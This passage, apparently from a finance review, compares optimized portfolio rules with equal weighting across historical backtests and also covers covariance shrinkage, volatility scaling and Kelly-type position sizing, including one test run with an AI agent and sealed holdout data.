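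They prove that this combination eventually grows as fast as the better of its two parts. If the investor puts half of the starting wealth in each, the total is always worth at least half of what the better portfolio alone would have produced. Its growth per period therefore trails the better portfolio's by at most ln 2 divided by the number of periods, which is 14 percentage points over five periods and 0.2 points over 300. In 500 simulations, the combination did not consistently beat its parts over five periods, but it matched the better one over 300.

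The result depends on the unusual assumption that option prices are based on the investor's mistaken value of u. Suppose the stock costs 100 and the put gives the right to sell it at 110. With u = 2 the put costs 36, but its fair price when u is 1.5 is only 22, so an investor who sells it at 36 profits from the mispricing. In this example, the option-selling portfolio from the simulations would grow by 15.6% a period, three times as fast as the best mixture of stock and bond for an investor who knew the true parameters. In a real market, the investor would have to trade at prices set by others, which may be closer to fair value than the investor's own estimate.

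The options also give no protection if the investor knows u but is wrong about the probability of a rise. In that case, all the portfolios have the same payoff as one another after a rise, and also after a fall, so the error affects them equally. With u fixed, that probability determines the stock's mean return, which is the hardest input to estimate.

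## Historical tests of optimized portfolios against equal weighting

Real markets may behave differently from simulated ones, so researchers also run backtests, which apply a portfolio rule to past returns as if an investor had followed it at the time. Nobody knows the true means and covariances behind those returns, so a backtest cannot measure how far a rule falls short of the optimum. Researchers usually compare the rule with equal weighting, or 1/N, which puts the same share of wealth in each of N assets. Equal weighting has no estimation error because it requires no estimates, but it ignores every difference between the assets.

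### Fourteen rules and seven datasets

Most backtests use a rolling window. A researcher with 40 years of monthly returns might estimate means and covariances from the first 120 months, compute the portfolio weights, and record the portfolio's return in month 121. The researcher then moves the window forward one month and repeats the procedure until the data run out. This gives 360 out-of-sample monthly returns.

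The best-known test, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), compared 14 rules with 1/N on seven sets of monthly returns. The figures below come from a 2006 draft, *1/N*, and some changed before publication.

Two datasets contain American industry portfolios and one contains national stock indexes. Another has three assets, the American market and two portfolios, one that bets on small companies and one that bets on cheap ones. The other three are versions of 20 American stock portfolios sorted by company size and by book value relative to market price. The rules include the plug-in rule, Jorion's shrinkage of the means, Pastor's prior based on asset-pricing theory, Kan and Zhou's three-fund rule and the minimum-variance portfolio. Some also appear in versions without short sales.

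DeMiguel and colleagues used 120-month windows and checked their results with 60-month windows. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the certainty equivalent for a Kelly investor (whose risk aversion is 1), and turnover, which is the total of all purchases and sales each month as a share of wealth. The next table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Plug-in rule, in sample | Plug-in rule, out of sample | 1/N |
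| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Size and value portfolios with four factors | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

The plug-in rule had a lower out-of-sample Sharpe ratio than 1/N in every dataset. In one industry dataset, its weights ranged from about −38,000 to +9,700 times wealth.

The remedies for estimation error helped, but rarely enough to beat 1/N by a statistically significant margin. Jorion's method had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N only in the three-asset dataset, and that difference was not significant. Its shrinkage intensity was between 31% and 66%, which left too much weight on the noisy sample means. The minimum-variance portfolio without short sales had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in four of the six datasets for which the draft gives results, but the difference was significant in only one. Only two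 certainty equivalents were significantly higher than that of 1/N. Both were for rules without short sales in the same dataset, at 0.90% and 0.88% a month compared with 0.73% for 1/N. Almost every rule also traded more than 1/N.

DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that none of the 14 rules was consistently better than 1/N, although several rules beat it in several datasets. They did not recommend 1/N as an investment strategy.

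A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real and valuable. If two portfolios' returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios after T years is roughly

√(2(1 − ρ)/T).

If the returns of an optimized portfolio and an equal-weighted (1/N) portfolio have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their annual Sharpe ratios is about 0.08 after 30 years. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios are 0.6 for the optimized portfolio and 0.5 for 1/N. At the same risk, the optimized portfolio earns a fifth more excess return, but the expected difference in Sharpe ratios would take 80 years to reach two standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, it would take 400 years. Most backtests are too short to distinguish a moderately better rule from one that is no better than 1/N.

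### The 3,000-month calculation

In another well-known result, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the plug-in rule needs about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50. They derived these figures from Kan and Zhou's formulas and two assumed Sharpe ratios, not from the backtest.

Let θ be the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and θ_e that of 1/N. An investor who splits wealth in the best possible way between the 1/N portfolio and cash has a certainty equivalent of θ_e²/(2γ). If the covariances are known, the plug-in rule has an expected certainty equivalent of (θ² − N/T)/(2γ). The plug-in rule is therefore better when

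T > N/(θ² − θ_e²).

For American stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues assumed a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 for the optimal portfolio (θ) and 0.12 for the equal-weighted one (θ_e). The formula then gives 3,086 months of data for 25 assets and 6,173 for 50, and errors in the covariance matrix raise both figures somewhat.

The number of months required depends heavily on the gap between the two Sharpe ratios. If θ is 0.20 and θ_e is 0.10, 25 assets require about 1,000 months. If the ratios are 0.40 and 0.20, a few hundred months are enough. In one of the draft's simulated markets, where 1/N is almost optimal, 25 assets require over 29,000 months. The figure of 3,000 months rests on the assumption that equal weighting captures 80% of the best attainable Sharpe ratio.

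The calculation also applies only to the plug-in rule at full size, but assumes that the 1/N investor holds exactly the right amount of risky assets. With known covariances and 25 assets, the plug-in investor would need about 2,000 months of data instead of about 3,100 if they could also scale all positions by the best constant multiplier. In simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, more sophisticated rules only moderately reduced the amount of data needed.

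The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularized the 500-year figure as evidence for simple rules of thumb. Collins often repeated it too, but decided to stop after reading the later literature, according to *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*.

### Objections to the test

Kritzman, Page and Turkington's *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) attributes the poor results of optimized portfolios against 1/N to the estimated means. They argue that no sensible investor would expect the average return of the last five or ten years to continue regardless of what it was. Collins gives their example of February 2009, when the S&P 500's return over the previous 60 months was −5.66% and that of a major bond index was about 3%. An investor who extrapolated those figures would expect stocks to lose money and still be riskier than bonds. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or made up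 plausible means, optimized portfolios beat 1/N out of sample.

Sampling theory supports using longer records, because they give more precise means. But anyone who chose plausible means in 2010 already knew which assets had done well. Plausible means are also a strong form of shrinkage, so their success would confirm that estimation error in recent averages is a serious problem. A 2025 restatement by the same authors defends optimization that is "thoughtfully applied," but this claim is hard to test because a backtest has to follow a fixed procedure.

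Notes on the 2010 paper on the website Reasonable Deviations list other advantages of 1/N, such as giving small companies more weight than the market does and buying assets after they have fallen. These could raise its returns in a backtest for reasons unrelated to estimation error. However, DeMiguel and colleagues also found 1/N hard to beat in simulations that had neither effect.

Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, find that an investor with even modest forecasting ability does much better with mean-variance optimization than with 1/N, and gains from having more assets to choose from. The result depends on this forecasting ability, which Collins doubts investors have.

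Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) argue in *It's All in the Timing* that the research design used by DeMiguel and colleagues produced portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. In their main tests, DeMiguel and colleagues required every rule to put all wealth into risky assets, so they divided each optimized position by the sum of all the positions.

Suppose two uncorrelated assets each have a standard deviation of 20% and estimated mean excess returns of 6% and −5%. The plug-in Kelly positions are 1.5 and −1.25. Dividing them by their sum, 0.25, so that they sum to 1 gives weights of 6 and −5. This raises the portfolio's estimated mean from 15% to 61% a year and its standard deviation from 39% to 156%. A very cautious investor would get the same portfolio, because risk aversion cancels out in the division. When the sum is close to zero, a small change in the estimates causes very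 large trades.

Kirby and Ostdiek found that mean-variance optimization often beats equal weighting, although trading costs can remove the advantage. They therefore developed two methods with lower turnover. Forced investment in risky assets cannot fully explain DeMiguel and colleagues' original result, because they found similar results for portfolios that could hold the riskless asset.

### Datasets that favour one side

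Another objection is that most of the assets in these tests are already diversified portfolios, so an investor loses little by weighting them equally. Simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues show how much this can matter. In them, one common factor drives all returns, and each asset also has its own independent noise. With ten assets and noise of 20% a year, 1/N achieves 92% of the best Sharpe ratio, and the plug-in rule still trails it with 360 months of data. With noise of 75% a year, 1/N achieves only 57%, and 360 months are enough for the plug-in rule to beat it.

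In historical data, however, optimizers have not done better with individual stocks. In *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification* (2016), Bowei Li tested 13 rules that earlier papers had presented as better than equal weighting (1/N). All 13 beat 1/N on a standard dataset of 25 American portfolios sorted by size and book value. Li then formed 6,000 datasets from randomly chosen American stocks. No rule beat 1/N significantly in more than 10% of these datasets, and most did worse than 1/N on average.

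Individual stocks have more noise of their own, which hurts 1/N but also makes their means harder to estimate. The standard datasets may even favour optimizers. Collins cites Valeriy Zakamulin's 2017 argument that low-volatility stocks have earned unusually good returns in these datasets, and that optimizers profit by holding more of them.

Li also proposed a rule that switches between 1/N and an optimized portfolio, using the estimated means, volatilities and correlations to predict which will do better. For each of the 13 optimized rules, switching between it and 1/N beat using either alone across the 6,000 datasets. The datasets all come from the American stock market, so they are not 6,000 independent tests.

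### Why equal weighting does so well

Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain the strength of 1/N with a market in which one factor accounts for all expected excess returns. Asset i then has an excess return of β_i R_m + ε_i, where R_m is the factor's excess return, β_i is the asset's exposure to it, and ε_i is noise that earns no reward. Averaging across N assets leaves the factor in place but cancels most of the noise. If the noise is independent across assets with standard deviation σ_ε, the Sharpe ratio of 1/N is

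θ_e = θ / √(1 + σ_ε²/(Nβ²σ_m²)),

where β is the average exposure and σ_m is the factor's standard deviation. With an average exposure of 1, a factor volatility of 16% and noise of 20%, 1/N attains 93% of the best Sharpe ratio with 10 assets, 97% with 25 and 99% with 100. Yuan and Zhou calibrated a similar model to American data, with correlated noise, and found 81% with five assets, 95% with 25 and 99% with 100.

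Estimated portfolios do not improve in this way as assets are added. When the number of assets grows in proportion to the number of observations, with a ratio of η = N/T, the plug-in rule's Sharpe ratio approaches

θ √[(1 − η)/(1 + η/θ²)].

If the best attainable Sharpe ratio is 0.5 a year and an investor has 120 months of data on 25 assets, the plug-in rule achieves about 0.13. In Yuan and Zhou's calibrated model, 1/N achieves 0.475. If 1/N attains 85% of the best Sharpe ratio, the formula implies that the plug-in rule needs 3,205 months of data to beat it with 25 assets, close to DeMiguel and colleagues' estimate.

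Yuan and Zhou also tested 1/N on randomly chosen stocks from the S&P 500 between 1957 and 2021. With 25 stocks, the annual Sharpe ratio averaged 0.55 before trading costs, compared with 0.49 for the index. Professional managers find the index hard to beat, so a portfolio that performs as well as the index should also be hard to beat.

Stock returns probably depend on more than one factor, though. Yuan and Zhou sorted the S&P 500 stocks into groups by size and computed the best in-sample portfolio of those groups. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 0.97 with 10 groups and 1.63 with 100, two to three times that of 1/N. They take this as evidence against the one-factor model.

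Much of that gap comes from overfitting. Kan and Zhou's correction for the in-sample Sharpe ratio lowers Yuan and Zhou's estimates for 10, 25, 50 and 100 groups to between 0.81 and 0.88. On the corrected estimates, an investor who knew the true means and covariances could have achieved a Sharpe ratio about 50% higher than that of 1/N. If the true maximum Sharpe ratio is 0.85 and that of 1/N is 0.55, an investor with 360 months of data should do better with the plug-in rule for up to about 26 assets, and better with 1/N for more than that.

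### Mixing equal weighting with an optimized portfolio

Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou proposed in 2011 that investors hold a mixture of the plug-in portfolio and 1/N. This applies shrinkage directly to the weights, with 1/N as a target that is biased but has no random error. If the covariances are known and the investor puts a share λ into the plug-in portfolio and the rest into 1/N at its best size, the expected loss is

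[(1 − λ)²(θ² − θ_e²) + λ²N/T]/(2γ),

and the best share is

λ* = (θ² − θ_e²)/(θ² − θ_e² + N/T).

For 25 assets and 120 months of data, with the Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12 from the 3,000-month calculation, λ* is only 4%. The mixture achieves 65% of the attainable certainty equivalent, compared with 64% for 1/N alone. For ten assets and 240 months of data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.40 and 0.20, λ* is 74%. The mixture then achieves 81%, compared with 74% for the plug-in rule and 25% for 1/N.

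Yuan and Zhou instead choose the mixture with the highest Sharpe ratio and allow for errors in the covariance matrix. Their formula raises the holding of 1/N relative to the plug-in portfolio by a factor of (1 + θ²)/(1 − η)², which is 1.6 in the example with 25 assets and 120 months. Yuan and Zhou report that Tu and Zhou's mixture beat 1/N in simulations with 25 assets and 240 months of data, but not with 120.

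Yuan and Zhou also tested mixtures on portfolios of American stocks sorted by size, with a 360-month window and returns from 2003 to 2022. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios.

| Assets | 1/N | Plug-in | Minimum variance | Plug-in mixed with 1/N | Minimum variance mixed with 1/N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
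| 20 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The plug-in rule beat 1/N with 20 assets and lost with 50, which is consistent with the estimated threshold of 26 assets, although that estimate comes only from S&P 500 stocks. With five or ten assets, mixing the plug-in rule with 1/N lowered its Sharpe ratio, possibly because the best mix also has to be estimated. Yuan and Zhou add that shorter windows gave worse results. With 19 years of returns, the standard error of each Sharpe ratio is about 0.23, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

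When there are more assets than observations, Yuan and Zhou recommend combining 1/N with information from outside the assets' own past returns. One source is anomalies, which are patterns in stock returns that standard theory does not explain. Yuan and Zhou built a portfolio from the 5% of 151 anomalies that had performed best over the previous ten years and combined it with 1/N. From 1983 to 2021, the combination raised the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.73 to 1.97. Portfolios chosen by machine learning raised it from 0.52 to as much as 1.26 between 1997 and 2020, or from 0.51 to 1.08 when the smallest companies were excluded.

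These gains are much larger than any from better estimation, but an investor in 1983 could not have earned them, because researchers discovered many of the anomalies later by studying the same returns. Yuan and Zhou warn that anomalies tend to weaken over time and that the results may not last.

### The same tests on data to 2023

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023 and trading costs of 0.5% of turnover. With 120-month windows, again no rule beat 1/N significantly in every dataset. But rules had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than 1/N in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the original study, and significantly higher certainty equivalents in 12 cases, compared with 2.

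The 19 wins come from 72 comparisons (12 rules on six datasets). Gelmini and Uberti count a result as significant at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce about seven wins if every rule were only as good as 1/N. Twelve of the 19 wins occurred in the two datasets of size and value portfolios, the type on which all 13 of Li's rules had succeeded.

Gelmini and Uberti attribute the additional wins to more volatile markets, but this explanation is uncertain. DeMiguel and colleagues had predicted that optimizers would do better if each asset had more volatility of its own, not if a crash hit all assets together.

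The length of the record had a clearer effect. There were 8 significant wins on the Sharpe ratio with 60-month windows, 19 with 120-month windows, and 24 with windows that grew as new data arrived. Growing windows had improved the optimized rules only slightly in the original study, but the later results support Kritzman and colleagues' case for longer samples.

With growing windows, Pastor's rule had a higher Sharpe ratio and a higher certainty equivalent than 1/N in all six datasets, and the difference in Sharpe ratio was significant in four. Gelmini and Uberti still conclude that no rule systematically beats 1/N, because they require a significant win in every dataset and on every measure. Even a much better rule could easily fail that test, because Sharpe ratios are so imprecise. But Pastor's rule stands out only after one has seen the results for all 12 rules, and its turnover in one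 dataset was more than 1,300% a month.

Another rule, which gives each asset an equal share of the portfolio's total risk, beat 1/N by a statistically significant margin in three datasets, but in two of them the monthly Sharpe ratio was only about 0.01 higher. Such a small difference was significant because the two portfolios were so similar.

### One history and many researchers

Backtests have some weaknesses that longer windows cannot fix. Researchers already know how markets behaved when they design a rule, so even out-of-sample returns, which are excluded from the rule's estimates, can influence its design. Researchers can also try many rules and publish those that work. Collins cites a 2018 study by Hsu and colleagues that found that most of the reported advantage of optimized portfolios disappears after correcting for this kind of selection.

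Historical tests also cover only one history, so a strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a disaster will have an excellent Sharpe ratio if the disaster has not happened yet. Results from one market may not hold in another. *Optimal and naive diversification in an emerging market* found that some mean-variance rules beat 1/N in China's A-share market, with a clear advantage when there were many assets, but minimum-variance rules did not. On American data, minimum-variance rules have usually done better than mean-variance rules, and having many assets has been a disadvantage.

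Trading costs can determine whether an optimized portfolio beats equal weighting. In Gelmini and Uberti's sector data, with 120-month windows and trading costs of 0.5%, 1/N had a turnover of 2% a month, which cost about 0.01 percentage points. The minimum-variance portfolio without short sales cost 0.03 points, while the plug-in rule, with a turnover of 288%, cost 1.4 points a month. A large investor in liquid funds might pay much less than 0.5%, but trades of that size would also move prices.

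The 1/N rule also depends on someone's judgment about what counts as an asset. Collins asks whether an investor with two bond funds and three stock funds should count five assets or two. Equal weighting puts 60% of wealth in stocks if the investor counts five, and 50% if the investor counts two. Researchers chose the assets in the backtests, and their choices already reflected some knowledge of how to diversify.

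These tests also give little guidance on how much to invest in risky assets, because the Sharpe ratio does not depend on the size of a position and every portfolio in the main tests was fully invested.

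## Historical tests of shrinkage, volatility scaling and Kelly sizing

Most historical records are too short to rank portfolio rules by Sharpe ratio, but volatility is much easier to measure. With ten years of daily returns, the standard error of a portfolio's volatility is about 1.4% of the volatility itself if returns are normal, and about 3% if extreme days are common. Researchers therefore usually judge a covariance estimate by the realized volatility of the minimum-variance portfolio it produces, which errors in estimated means cannot affect.

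### Lower risk from better covariances

Ledoit and Wolf (2017), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage of the Covariance Matrix for Portfolio Selection*, compared covariance estimators on past stock returns. With 100 stocks, the minimum-variance portfolio built from the sample covariance matrix had an annual volatility of 13.11%. Nonlinear shrinkage, which corrects each eigenvalue separately, lowered this to 10.99%. It also beat their earlier linear method, and the improvement grew with the number of stocks. They chose the corrections to minimize the portfolio's variance on new data, which matters to investors, rather than the squared error in the matrix.

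If both portfolios had a mean excess return of 6%, the lower volatility would raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.46 to 0.55. For a Kelly investor who knew this mean, excess growth would be 42% higher, because it is proportional to the square of the Sharpe ratio.

Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén (2021), in *Is the empirical out-of-sample variance an informative risk measure*, derive how much unnecessary risk the sample matrix causes. If V is the lowest attainable variance, the portfolio's variance on new data is about

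V/(1 − N/T)

when there are many assets and the distribution of returns does not change. With 100 stocks and 250 daily returns, volatility is 29% higher than necessary. For estimates from a record of that length, a realized volatility of 13.11% would imply an attainable minimum of about 10.2%, and nonlinear shrinkage would close roughly 70% of the gap.

Bodnar and his co-authors also warn that comparing realized variances can make it hard to see differences between estimators. In some markets the lowest attainable variance falls toward zero as the number of assets grows, and the variance of every estimated portfolio falls with it. One portfolio can then have twice the variance of another while both variances look negligible. The researchers therefore recommend measuring each variance relative to the lowest attainable one.

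Better covariance estimates also help an investor who has forecasts of returns. In a test on American stocks from 1983 to 2002, Ledoit and Wolf simulated a fund manager who tries to beat an index by 3% a year. They made the manager's forecasts by adding random noise to the returns that actually followed, which guaranteed that the forecasts had some skill. The manager could not sell short or put more than 10% in one stock, and estimated the covariances from 60 months of returns.

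Shrinking the covariance matrix toward a constant correlation typically raised the manager's information ratio by about 50%. This ratio is the mean return above the index divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Shrinkage improved the ratio for every index size from 30 to 500 stocks and also reduced turnover. The ban on short sales already has some of the effect of shrinkage, as Jagannathan and Ma showed, but explicit shrinkage still improved the result. The test did not cover managers without forecasting skill.

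More recent methods have reduced risk further. Parolya (2022) reports that stabilizing the covariance matrix and also shrinking the portfolio weights gave a lower variance than nonlinear shrinkage in most scenarios, and the lowest turnover of all the methods compared. *Nonlinear Shrinkage for Higher Moments Estimation in Large Portfolios* (Ruelloux, Bongiorno and Challet, 2026) extends nonlinear shrinkage to fourth moments, which measure how often assets have extreme returns together. A hundred assets have 5,050 variances and covariances but about 4.4 million distinct fourth moments, so their sample estimates are extremely noisy. On stocks from the Russell 1000 index of large American companies, the corrected estimates lowered both the volatility and the kurtosis of portfolios chosen by penalizing variance and fourth moments.

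### Shrunken means and covariances in six markets

Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested both shrunken means and shrunken covariances, combining five estimates of the means with up to eleven of the covariance matrix. They used daily returns on American, Indian, British and Japanese stocks from September 2012 to June 2024. They built each portfolio from one year of past returns, without short selling, and held it for three months, six months or a year before estimating again.

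They ranked the portfolios with data envelopment analysis, which combines several performance measures into one score. For each portfolio, the method uses the weighting of return, risk and turnover that favours that portfolio most. A score above 1 means no other portfolio in the comparison does as well under that weighting. The scores only rank the portfolios, so a score of 1.20 does not mean 20% more return or 20% less risk.

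The best all-round covariance estimate was a form of linear shrinkage by Ledoit and Wolf. Its target gives every stock the same variance and every pair of stocks the same covariance. The next table shows the scores on all ten measures for portfolios held for three months.

| Market | Stocks | Plug-in rule | Minimum variance, sample matrix | Minimum variance, shrunken matrix | Sample means, shrunken matrix |
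| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dow Jones 30 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Nifty 50 (India) | 48 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| FTSE 100 (UK) | 92 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| S&P 500 | 453 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Russell 1000 | 664 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| TOPIX 1500 (Japan) | 1,451 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Shrinking the covariance matrix improved the minimum-variance portfolio in five of the six markets, though only marginally in India. In Japan the sample matrix did better, even though it was estimated from only 260 days of returns on 1,451 stocks and therefore had no inverse. An investor free to sell short could have combined those stocks into portfolios with an estimated variance of zero. The ban on short sales ruled out most of these portfolios and probably made the sample matrix usable.

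Yadav and colleagues found that no portfolio with shrunken means ranked first overall in any of the six markets. When they ranked portfolios on all ten measures, minimum-variance portfolios, which ignore the means, came first in five markets. When they counted only return and return relative to risk, portfolios with unshrunken sample means came first in four markets and minimum-variance portfolios in the other two.

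This result is surprising because sampling theory strongly favours shrinkage here. For a stock with 30% volatility, the standard error of a mean estimated from one year of returns is 30 percentage points. But the data include only companies that were still in their index in June 2024. A company whose shares soared in 2015 and collapsed in 2018 would probably be missing, so buying recent winners looks safer than it was. Shrinking the means reduces the benefit from this bias. Stocks that have done well over the past year have also tended to keep doing well for some months, a pattern known as momentum. A one-year sample mean may therefore be a useful forecast even if it is a poor estimate of a stock's long-run mean.

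The winning margins were also small. The winners' average scores on the return measures ranged from 1.001 to 1.019 across the three holding periods. These results are weak evidence against Jorion's method, which also had little success against equal weighting in DeMiguel and colleagues' tests.

Gains from shrinking means are also much harder to detect than gains from shrinking covariances. If shrinkage raised a portfolio's mean return by one percentage point a year, and the difference between the old and new returns had a standard deviation of 5% a year, the improvement would take 100 years to reach two standard errors. The reduction in volatility from 13.11% to 10.99% would be clear within a few years.

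### Dividing by the current variance

All these methods need a covariance matrix for the period ahead, and variances change. De Nard, Ledoit and Wolf (2025), in *Improved Tracking-Error Management for Active and Passive Investing*, combine shrinkage with multivariate GARCH models, which let variances and correlations change from day to day. Managers could control deviations from a benchmark significantly better with this combination than with the sample covariance matrix.

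An investor with a single asset can respond to changing variance with a simple rule. The Kelly fraction at time t is μ_t/σ_t². If the mean is constant, or the investor has no way of telling when it changes, the position should be

f_t = c/σ_t²,

where c is a constant. Under full Kelly, c is the mean excess return, and a more cautious investor chooses a smaller number. This rule, known as volatility management or volatility scaling, uses the input that investors can forecast best, because volatility comes in clusters.

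Suppose the volatility in the running example is 12% half the time and 25.6% the other half, which leaves the average variance unchanged. If the mean is always 6%, the Kelly investor holds 4.2 times wealth in calm periods and 0.9 times in turbulent ones. Annual excess growth differs greatly across Merton's three possibilities for the mean. The next table shows it when the mean averages 6% and the investor chooses the best c.

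| How the mean changes | Best constant position | Best position proportional to 1/σ_t² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| Rises in proportion to σ_t | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Rises in proportion to σ_t² | 4.5% | 2.7% |

Volatility scaling helps only if the reward for risk rises proportionally less than volatility. Much of the gain depends on leverage. If the mean stays the same but the investor can hold at most 1.5 times wealth, growth is only 5.1%.

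In *Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2017), Alan Moreira and Tyler Muir tested volatility scaling on the American stock market, several well-known stock strategies and a currency strategy. Each month they divided the position in a portfolio by the variance of its daily returns in the previous month. Volatility changed without a proportional change in mean returns, and the scaled portfolios earned returns that their exposure to the original portfolios could not explain. For the American market, this unexplained return, or alpha, was 4.9% a year.

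Scott Cederburg and three co-authors disputed the practical value of this result in 2020, after testing 103 stock strategies. They also usually found positive alphas, but the scaled portfolios did not systematically outperform the originals in direct comparisons.

A positive alpha does not mean that the scaled portfolio beats the original. It means that some mixture of the two would have done so. If a is the alpha divided by the standard deviation of the return that the original portfolio doesn't explain, the best mixture has a squared Sharpe ratio of

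θ² + a².

Moreira and Muir estimate an annual appraisal ratio of 0.33 for the volatility-managed market portfolio. Combining that portfolio with the market itself would raise a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 to about 0.52, but only for an investor who knew the right weights. Those weights depend on the mean returns of both portfolios, and the alphas were estimated from the whole historical record, which investors did not have when they chose their weights.

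An investor acting in real time has to estimate the weights from earlier data. The scaled portfolio acts as a second asset, with another mean to estimate. Under the earlier rule for adding an asset, it is worth including only if a² exceeds 1/T. Even if the return distribution stays the same, this takes about nine years of data when a is 0.33 and 25 years when it is 0.2.

Cederburg and co-authors found that the relationship between the scaled and original portfolios changed over time. They gave this instability as the main reason that mixtures of the two chosen in real time generally had lower Sharpe ratios and certainty equivalents than the original portfolios. Volatility was predictable, but investors still needed information about means to profit from predicting it.

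*Conformal Kelly* provides a smaller and more recent comparison between two of its benchmark portfolios. The first holds eight exchange-traded funds, four of American stocks and four of commodities, with less weight on the more volatile funds and a constant total exposure of twice wealth. The second is similar but adjusts its exposure to keep volatility near 10%. The second had a higher Sharpe ratio both in 2016–2021 (1.08 against 0.97) and from 2022 to September 2024 (0.90 against 0.71), but each difference is less than one standard error if the two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.9.

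### Kelly portfolios on real returns

There are few historical tests of Kelly portfolios themselves. Besides running simulations, Han and colleagues tested three versions of the Kelly rule on historical American stock data. The shrunken and unbiased weights both had advantages over the plug-in weights in the long run. But the plug-in rule is an easy benchmark to beat, since theory predicts that it often does worse than cash.

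*Conformal Kelly* describes a stricter test. Its author, Robert Jacob Ryan, had an AI agent try about 200 versions of a Kelly-type rule on the eight funds, using returns from 2016 to 2021. Ryan withheld the later data until he had fixed two final versions of the rule, nine benchmarks and the criteria for success.

For each fund, the rule estimates a mean return over the next 21 trading days from past returns and recent volatility, and shrinks this forecast heavily toward the fund's long-run average. The volatility estimate comes from conformal prediction, which uses the size of past forecast errors to set a range that should contain a chosen share of future returns, here 75%. The rule then invests 15% of the Kelly fraction in each fund. No position may exceed 75% of wealth, and long and short positions together may not exceed twice wealth. The test assumes that trading costs 0.05% of turnover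 and that borrowing is free.

The main version of the rule did well on the data used to develop it, but not on the sealed data. In the next table, growth is the annual logarithmic rate after trading costs, and a drawdown is a fall from the previous peak in wealth.

| Portfolio | Growth, 2016–2021 | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Growth, 2022–2024 | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
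| Equal weighting | 11.9% | 0.84 | 33% | 9.5% | 0.71 | 19% |
| Equal weighting, twice wealth | 21.3% | 0.84 | 57% | 16.8% | 0.71 | 35% |
| Less weight on volatile funds, twice wealth | 22.3% | 0.97 | 52% | 15.8% | 0.71 | 35% |
| Kelly-type rule | 28.5% | 1.34 | 28% | 8.5% | 0.45 | 37% |

Turnover was about 14 times wealth a year in the first period and 16 times in the second. Interest of 4% on borrowed money would have reduced the rule's growth in the second period from 8.5% to 4.7%. But the sealed period is too short to show that the rule is worse than its benchmarks. The 95% interval for its growth relative to equal weighting at twice wealth runs from 30 percentage points below to 11 above.

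The portfolio following the rule lost about a quarter of its value in 2022, when stocks fell and the volatility of the S&P 500 fund nearly doubled. The volatility estimates reacted slowly, and only 59% of returns that year fell inside ranges that should have contained 75%. Ryan calculates that this error would have made uncapped positions almost twice as large as they should have been. The cap prevented that, so the simplest explanation for the loss is that the portfolio held mostly stocks in a falling market.

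Because of the exposure cap, the test also cannot show whether half Kelly beats full Kelly. In the first period, the rule's total exposure before the cap averaged 4.3 times wealth and exceeded the limit of 2 on 98% of days. Reducing every position by a moderate factor, as fractional Kelly does, therefore changed almost nothing. The test compares ways of dividing a nearly fixed exposure among eight funds.

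Ryan also tried cutting all positions after returns had fallen below the predicted ranges unusually often. In 2016–2021 this reduced the largest drawdown from 28% to 20%, but also lowered annual growth by 2.6 percentage points. The warnings peaked after a shock, while prices were recovering, so the investor sold near the bottom. On the sealed data, the largest drawdown fell from 37% to 32%, but the Sharpe ratio also fell, from 0.45 to 0.42, which failed the criterion set in advance.

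### Sizing assets together or one by one

In the 2016–2021 data, the multivariate Kelly formula, Σ⁻¹μ, did much worse than a rule that sizes each asset separately, although it accounts for correlations and should do better. Growth was 2% to 18% a year, depending on how strongly Ryan shrank the covariance matrix, compared with about 28% when he ignored correlations. Turnover was 11 to 20 times wealth.

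The earlier pair of equally good assets with a correlation of 0.9 helps explain why. With typical errors in the means, the multivariate rule held 4.3 and −2.7 times wealth in them. Capping total exposure at twice wealth shrinks these positions to 1.2 and −0.8, and true excess growth is 1.9% a year. Sizing each asset separately from the same estimates, under the same cap, gives positions of 1.2 and 0.8 and growth of 4.4%. The mistaken short position uses up part of the allowed exposure and cancels most of the long position's expected excess return.

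An investor with accurate estimates of the means could gain from the multivariate rule even under a cap. Ryan's funds were also an unfavourable case, because four of them hold overlapping groups of American stocks, which encourages opposing positions, and those stocks rose strongly in those years.

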